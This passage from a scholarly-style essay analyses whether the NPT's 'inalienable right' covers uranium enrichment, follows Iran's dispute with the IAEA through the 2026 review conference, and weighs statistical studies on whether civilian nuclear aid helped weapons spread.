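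The narrow reading has several versions. In a legal memorandum reprinted in Sokolski's collection, Eldon Greenberg starts from the broad wording of Article I, which forbids helping a non-nuclear state towards a weapon "in any way". He argues that some activities bring a country so close to a bomb that calling them peaceful does not make them comply with the treaty. He would presume that an activity is meant to produce a weapon when the risk is great, the civilian justification is poor and safeguards may not work. Robert Zarate adds an argument from the preamble, where members agree to share the "benefits" of nuclear technology. He thinks they could provide the benefits of enrichment by supplying fuel, much as Article V offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without handing over the explosives.

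Henry Sokolski puts most weight on timely warning. He argues that because safeguards are meant to prevent diversion, inspectors must be able to detect it early enough for other governments to act. A government with separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium might need only days or hours to put it into a prepared weapon. Accounting at large plants is also imprecise. In 2005 Britain reported nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium missing from the books of a reprocessing plant, enough for about five crude bombs. Japan had reported a shortfall of 206 kilograms at its pilot plant, built up over fifteen years. Measurement errors and material stuck in pipes can cause such gaps, so they don't prove theft, but a gap of 30 kilograms leaves inspectors unable to rule out the loss of 8 kilograms.

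This argument is persuasive as a warning about policy, but it fits poorly with the treaty's text. Article III, which Sokolski relies on, refers to international exchange of equipment for the "processing, use or production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". The model safeguards agreement makes "timely detection" its aim, but it also lists reprocessing and enrichment plants among the facilities to inspect, so the governments that drafted it evidently expected non-nuclear states to have such plants. Zarate's comparison with Article V is also weaker than it looks, because the treaty's drafters banned peaceful explosives by name in Articles I and II and could have banned enrichment in the same way.

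The negotiators considered stopping states before they reached the point of making a weapon. A Soviet draft of 1965 would have forbidden non-nuclear states to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, compared manufacture to a ladder with many rungs and asked which one the treaty should block. A Burmese delegate suggested that giving up weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissile material. Zarate quotes both delegates in support of the narrow reading of the "inalienable right", but the final text forbids only manufacture and acquisition. In November 1967 Switzerland told the superpowers that it understood "manufacture" to exclude enrichment and plutonium extraction for civil purposes.

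The most useful evidence is an answer William Foster gave the Senate in 1968. Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that neither enrichment nor stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II if safeguards applied. Shaker treats this as a guide to what the treaty allows. Greenberg stresses Foster's qualifications: safeguards alone would not settle whether an activity complied, and evidence that its purpose was a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. These qualifications support judging an activity by its purpose, but not Greenberg's further step of presuming a weapons purpose when a plant makes no economic sense. He argues that the negotiators expected plutonium fuel to become economical and that the treaty should be interpreted differently because it has not, but this would make a country's legal rights depend on the price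 of uranium.

Governments have mostly acted as though members may enrich under safeguards. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to develop centrifuge enrichment together on 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT entered into force. Japan and Brazil later built enrichment plants. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that countries without working plants should forgo enrichment and reprocessing in return for reliable fuel supplies, Australia, Canada, Argentina and South Africa were among those unwilling to give up the option. Even Ford's statement a year later only described the treaty as "silent" on a right to the full fuel cycle. Sokolski told Congress that Ford had sought approval for a stronger statement, probably one denying any automatic right to develop these technologies, but had not received it.

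Suppliers have restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment for decades, which the treaty allows. The best account of the law is therefore close to Goodman's. A member may enrich and reprocess under safeguards, but it cannot demand the technology from others. If it hides nuclear work or diverts material, it loses the presumption that its programme is peaceful.

### Iran's claim

Iran belongs to the NPT and has long claimed an inalienable right to enrich uranium. According to a later essay by Ford in Sokolski's collection, Iran had a centrifuge programme by 1985, received designs through the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network from 1987, and imported uranium for the machines in 1991. Its safeguards agreement required it to report this work to the IAEA, but it did not. The programme became public in August 2002, and on 24 September 2005 the Board of Governors found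 Iran in non-compliance. The UN Security Council later imposed sanctions and ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

Even the broad reading doesn't protect secret enrichment, because it covers only activities under safeguards. The harder issue was what Iran could do under inspection. In 2005 it offered to accept more intrusive inspections and run only a small pilot plant. Sokolski and George Perkovich objected that no inspections could make enrichment there safe. In the 2015 nuclear deal, six powers let Iran enrich to a low level under strict limits, even though the Board had found it in breach. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond the limits.

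On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant in 2025, but inspectors have never seen it. Further attacks hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

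The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, so most of the enrichment work needed for weapon grade was already done. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Agency could not establish the stock's size, composition or location. In the quarter before the Board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

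At that meeting, on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In September Iran had called routine inspections under attack "materially impracticable". Director General Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

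Iran's safeguards agreement stays in force for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, so Grossi is right about the obligation. Najafi is also right that the bombing came before the loss of access. But enrichment at an uninspected plant is not safeguarded, even after an attack, and Iran cannot rely on the broad reading of the "inalienable right" while it keeps inspectors out.

Iran also argues that the sanctions and the attacks violated its rights under Article IV. That argument is difficult to sustain because the article's words "Nothing in this Treaty" govern how to interpret the NPT and do not limit the Security Council's powers under the UN Charter. Whether the attacks were lawful depends mainly on the Charter's rules on the use of force and on the laws of war. Goodman notes that many countries, though not all, think attacks on nuclear facilities break the laws of war.

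Iran's case gives mixed support to Sokolski's argument about warning. Inspectors missed Iran's secret work for years, but they later kept close track of its declared uranium until they lost access. When inspectors lose track of a stock enriched to 60 per cent, other governments have little time to respond, whether or not the law allows the enrichment.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. At the conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, they failed to agree on one for the third time in a row. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that he described paragraph 15 as a very important reason. Its wording was that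 Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Diplomats at the talks said the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to be named, and objected that the draft had dropped an earlier version's condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. The quarrel had begun on the first day, when the United States opposed Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Many other states wanted the document to express concern about the Board's non-compliance finding. Viet said other sections caused difficulties too, and members argued over Russia's war and the safety of Ukraine's nuclear power plants.

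Paragraph 15 would not have settled anything about Article IV. Article II already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear-weapon state, to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and the quoted sentence does not mention enrichment. The delegations disagreed about whether to single out Iran and whether to condemn the countries that had bombed it. Iran's complaint about the attacks touches on its claim to peaceful nuclear energy, but a government could condemn the bombing of safeguarded plants while holding either view of the right to enrich. Review conferences usually avoid that older disagreement by quoting the treaty without explaining it. Goodman considers this the only kind of text on rights that can win consensus. The two previous conferences also failed over other issues, in 2015 over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over Russia's occupation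 of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

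## Did promoting nuclear technology help weapons to spread?

Deals between governments, the IAEA's technical cooperation and the NPT's promise of access to nuclear technology should be judged separately, though critics of Atoms for Peace have often blamed them together. The sale of a reactor under weak conditions, for example, is poor evidence that an IAEA course in radiotherapy helped weapons to spread.

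### Hours from a bomb

Leonard Beaton, a writer on defence, warned in *Must the Bomb Spread?* (1966) that civilian reactors were bringing plutonium within reach of more governments, giving them the option of a bomb. Ten years later the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter developed this warning in an essay reprinted in Sokolski's collection, arguing that a country could come within hours of a bomb without plainly breaking its promises. It could separate plutonium or import highly enriched uranium for civilian research and let inspectors count it. Meanwhile its scientists could design a weapon and test the non-nuclear parts, which cooperation agreements did not prevent. Inspectors would have nothing to report until the government seized the material, which is the problem of late warning that Sokolski also raises.

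Wohlstetter compared such a country with the United States in the spring of 1947. American plutonium bombs were then in pieces, and workers had to glue the explosives together with slow-drying adhesive. A skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the United States had no such team. A non-nuclear state could now get closer to a working bomb than the United States was then, while keeping to the rules.

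American exports had helped make this possible. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, the United States sent West Germany 2,710 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 349 kilograms of separated plutonium for research. Japan received 697 kilograms of the uranium and 104 kilograms of the plutonium. At the same time, American officials were trying to stop sales of the plants that make these materials.

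Fischer replied that the technology would have spread anyway, and that governments decided whether to build weapons according to their security needs. His first point resembles Hall's 1956 argument about rival suppliers. His second is close to Wohlstetter's own view that political will mattered more than technical competence. Wohlstetter listed failed predictions that had ignored political will, including C. P. Snow's claim in 1960 that a dozen or more states might have the bomb within about six years. West Germany and Japan received large amounts of American nuclear material but never built a bomb.

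But Fischer's reply is a better explanation of which countries built weapons than of how quickly or cheaply they could build them. Wohlstetter worried that a country already close to a bomb would need only a small push, and that its neighbours would want to get equally close.

### India's test and the American response

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from the CIRUS research reactor, and India separated it in its own plant. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. India had promised both governments that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, but neither arranged for inspectors to check. CIRUS was not an IAEA project, and the Agency had no safeguards there.

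The Indian government called the explosion peaceful. According to Wohlstetter, Canada and the United States had said for years that no nuclear explosive could count as exclusively peaceful, but they had not persuaded India. After the test, American officials held that India had violated only Canada's interpretation, and they tried to hide India's use of American heavy water.

India is the clearest case in support of the charge, since civilian aid directly produced the material for a bomb. Still, the aid may have affected when India got the bomb more than whether it did. In 1985 India started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor that it had built itself, although its engineers had by then worked with CIRUS for 25 years.

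Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) explains that the law made American nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear plants, including those the United States had not supplied. A non-nuclear-weapon state could no longer import American fuel for one reactor while making plutonium in another that was closed to inspectors. The IAEA had already decided in 1977 to stop helping countries with enrichment and reprocessing.

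### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards as a member of the NPT, which should have closed the gap that India had used, but inspectors spent their time checking declared material at declared sites. After Israel bombed the French-supplied Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued enrichment in secret. By Miller's account, it was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

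Iraq's lack of a nuclear power programme misled American intelligence. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Miller takes this as evidence that a government wanting to avoid attention does better without a civilian power programme.

Civilian supply did give Iraq one shortcut. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to recover highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had provided, but the Gulf War stopped it. The fuel was under safeguards, so this was very nearly the manoeuvre Wohlstetter had described.

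In 1997 the Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol, a model for agreements that supplement comprehensive safeguards. A state that adopts it must tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, which may contain traces of undeclared enrichment or reprocessing. But no state has to accept the protocol, and it does not remove the danger Wohlstetter described.

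### Agreements, reactors and bombs

These cases show how aid can contribute to a weapon, but not how often it does. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed by pairs of governments between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found the link even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, and concluded that no nuclear assistance was free of proliferation risk.

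An agreement is only a rough measure of help, since it may lead to nothing. Miller counts more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor.

A deeper difficulty is that a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign cooperation agreements, because they bring it trained people and equipment. Agreements and weapons programmes would then go together even if the agreements had changed no government's mind. Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices. They mostly followed strategic interests, so aid often went to countries with dangerous enemies, which had their own reasons to want a bomb.

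In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four scholars responded to *Spreading Temptation* in an exchange with its author. One of the four, Kroenig, had already published results that pointed to a narrower danger. His *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looked only at sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, with enrichment or reprocessing plants, or with obtaining large amounts of weapon-grade material. His data covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that a country that had received sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given period as one that had not.

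Kroenig dealt with selection in two ways. He compared recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, and the estimate rose to about thirteen times. But he could match countries only on things like wealth and rivalry, not on their governments' secret intentions. His other test is more convincing because it covered only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes at some point, all of which wanted a bomb, though some surely wanted it more than others. Among these countries, sensitive assistance still made success more than four times as likely.

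The result rests on very few cases. Nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan did so after receiving sensitive assistance. Leaving out any two of these three makes the finding statistically insignificant. Some of the help was also openly military. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers watch French nuclear tests. Kroenig's study is therefore good evidence against sharing bomb designs and reprocessing plants, but it provides much less evidence about ordinary civilian promotion. When he tested the effect of help with building research or power reactors, recipients appeared less likely to acquire weapons, though the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

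Miller asked a different question, whether countries that generate nuclear electricity, or are building plants to do so, are more likely to seek weapons. He examined each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. The answer depends on what counts as a nuclear energy programme:

| Status of power reactors | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| One or more operating | 0.17% |
| None operating | 0.25% |
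| One or more operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% |

Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level. These events are also rare: the 0.17 per cent figure for the 592 observations with an operating reactor represents a single case, Argentina. Miller then ran nine models, most allowing for differences in wealth, industry or politics. None showed a significant effect, and in seven the estimated effect was towards less proliferation. The least favourable estimate, once he allowed for wealth and industry, was that an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by seven.

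With so few cases, Miller's data could easily miss a moderate effect, as he acknowledges, but they make a large one unlikely. His list of 28 countries that had energy programmes and never pursued weapons also suggests that any effect was not large. Among countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

Miller's findings do not rule out the possibility that Atoms for Peace helped weapons to spread, however, because he left out research reactors. India made its plutonium in a research reactor, and Atoms for Peace distributed many of them. He excluded them because he wanted to inform the debate about new power plants, and because a broader test would be almost circular, since any weapons programme needs some nuclear knowledge and equipment. His results and Fuhrmann's can both be right if early training and research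 reactors help a weapons programme more than commercial power stations do.

### The Agency's own aid

In a 2014 study that Miller cites, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's technical cooperation separately. They counted each country's projects from 1972 to 2000 and focused on those involving reactors and the early stages of the fuel cycle, such as finding uranium and making fuel. A typical country had 0.7 such projects at a time. When the number rose to 4.1, the estimated chance that the country had a weapons programme in a given year rose fivefold but remained low, going from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent. For a country in Iran's position in 2000, a similar increase in projects added 12 percentage points to the estimated chance.

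In the study, bilateral aid no longer had a significant effect once IAEA projects were taken into account. The data begin in 1972, however, so they exclude the French aid to Israel and the building of India's CIRUS reactor.

Brown and Kaplow accept that selection could explain part of their result, so they looked at timing. Countries with more fuel-cycle projects were somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme up to three years later, although the evidence at three years was weak. Among countries that already had a programme, the number of projects did not predict whether it would still be running three years later, which suggests that governments pursuing weapons were also seeking useful help.

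Their most specific example comes from Pakistan. A former safeguards inspector told them that IAEA projects had helped develop every source of the uranium used in Pakistan's weapons programme, and had supported the plant that processed it. If that is accurate, the Agency contributed to a weapons programme without supplying any sensitive technology. But this is one person's account, and Pakistan still needed enrichment technology, which it had acquired elsewhere.

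The Agency helped Iran with medicine, farming and the safety of the Bushehr power plant, among other fields. In November 2006 the Board withheld help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor that Iran was building at Arak. The reactor would have been well suited to making plutonium, and the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend sensitive nuclear work. The following month the Council restricted technical cooperation with Iran mainly to humanitarian and safety purposes. Iran had its centrifuge technology by March 2007, when the Board halted or cut back 22 of the 55 projects involving the country.

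The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the IAEA's technical cooperation in 2009. It found that American officials had screened 1,565 proposed projects for the years 1998 to 2006, usually seeing only the title. They identified 43 as possible proliferation risks, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. The auditors also reported that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, had together received more than $55 million in aid between 1997 and 2007. They suggested that Congress consider withholding the American share of aid to such countries.

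The State Department opposed withholding money. IAEA officials replied that they judged requests on technical merit and did not divide members into good and bad countries. That is a reasonable rule for cancer treatment, and because the $55 million total includes such work, it is a poor measure of help to weapons programmes. The missing project descriptions are a more serious problem. Nobody can judge from a project's title whether it might help a weapons programme, and the 43 projects that officials picked out may not have been the riskiest.

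### Leverage and membership

Promotion also gave suppliers influence over the countries they helped. Taiwan and South Korea both began weapons programmes and then, in the 1970s, started building nuclear power plants that depended on American equipment and fuel. The United States threatened to cut off supplies. Miller reports that at a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon provide half the island's electricity. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

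Sweden had planned to produce electricity and plutonium for weapons together. By the early 1960s its engineers had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States would supply the fuel on condition of inspections, which made the military plan much harder to carry out.

Miller calls these easy cases for his argument, since all three governments were friendly with Washington, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American military protection. His broader evidence is that countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years if they had an energy programme, compared with 8.9 per cent if they did not. American intelligence underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with energy programmes in about 15 per cent of declassified assessments, compared with 52 per cent for countries without them. But it overestimated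 the first group's weapons programmes more often, so energy programmes attracted suspicion without making the assessments much more accurate.

This leverage came from trade between governments. The NPT's promise of access may have helped in a different way, by persuading countries to join and admit inspectors. *At What Cost Perfection?* describes that promise as part of what it took to secure the treaty, which fits the demands Mexico, Nigeria and Italy made during the negotiations. Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire weapons, and suggested that the bargain might explain why reactor aid seemed to reduce the risk. Brown and Kaplow found no significant link between ratifying the treaty and having a weapons programme. Selection makes both results harder to interpret, because governments with no interest in a bomb had the least to lose by joining.

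For many years a country could also get much of the technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brown and Kaplow counted 166 IAEA projects in Pakistan since 1973. The American law of 1978, and the similar rule that other suppliers adopted in 1992, gave countries outside the treaty a stronger reason to accept comprehensive safeguards, but India still refused. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek changes to the law so that the United States could resume civilian nuclear trade with India. According to an analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this proposal could harm non-proliferation. The United States and the other main suppliers exempted India in 2008, although it kept its weapons. According to Sokolski, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea then called for similar treatment.
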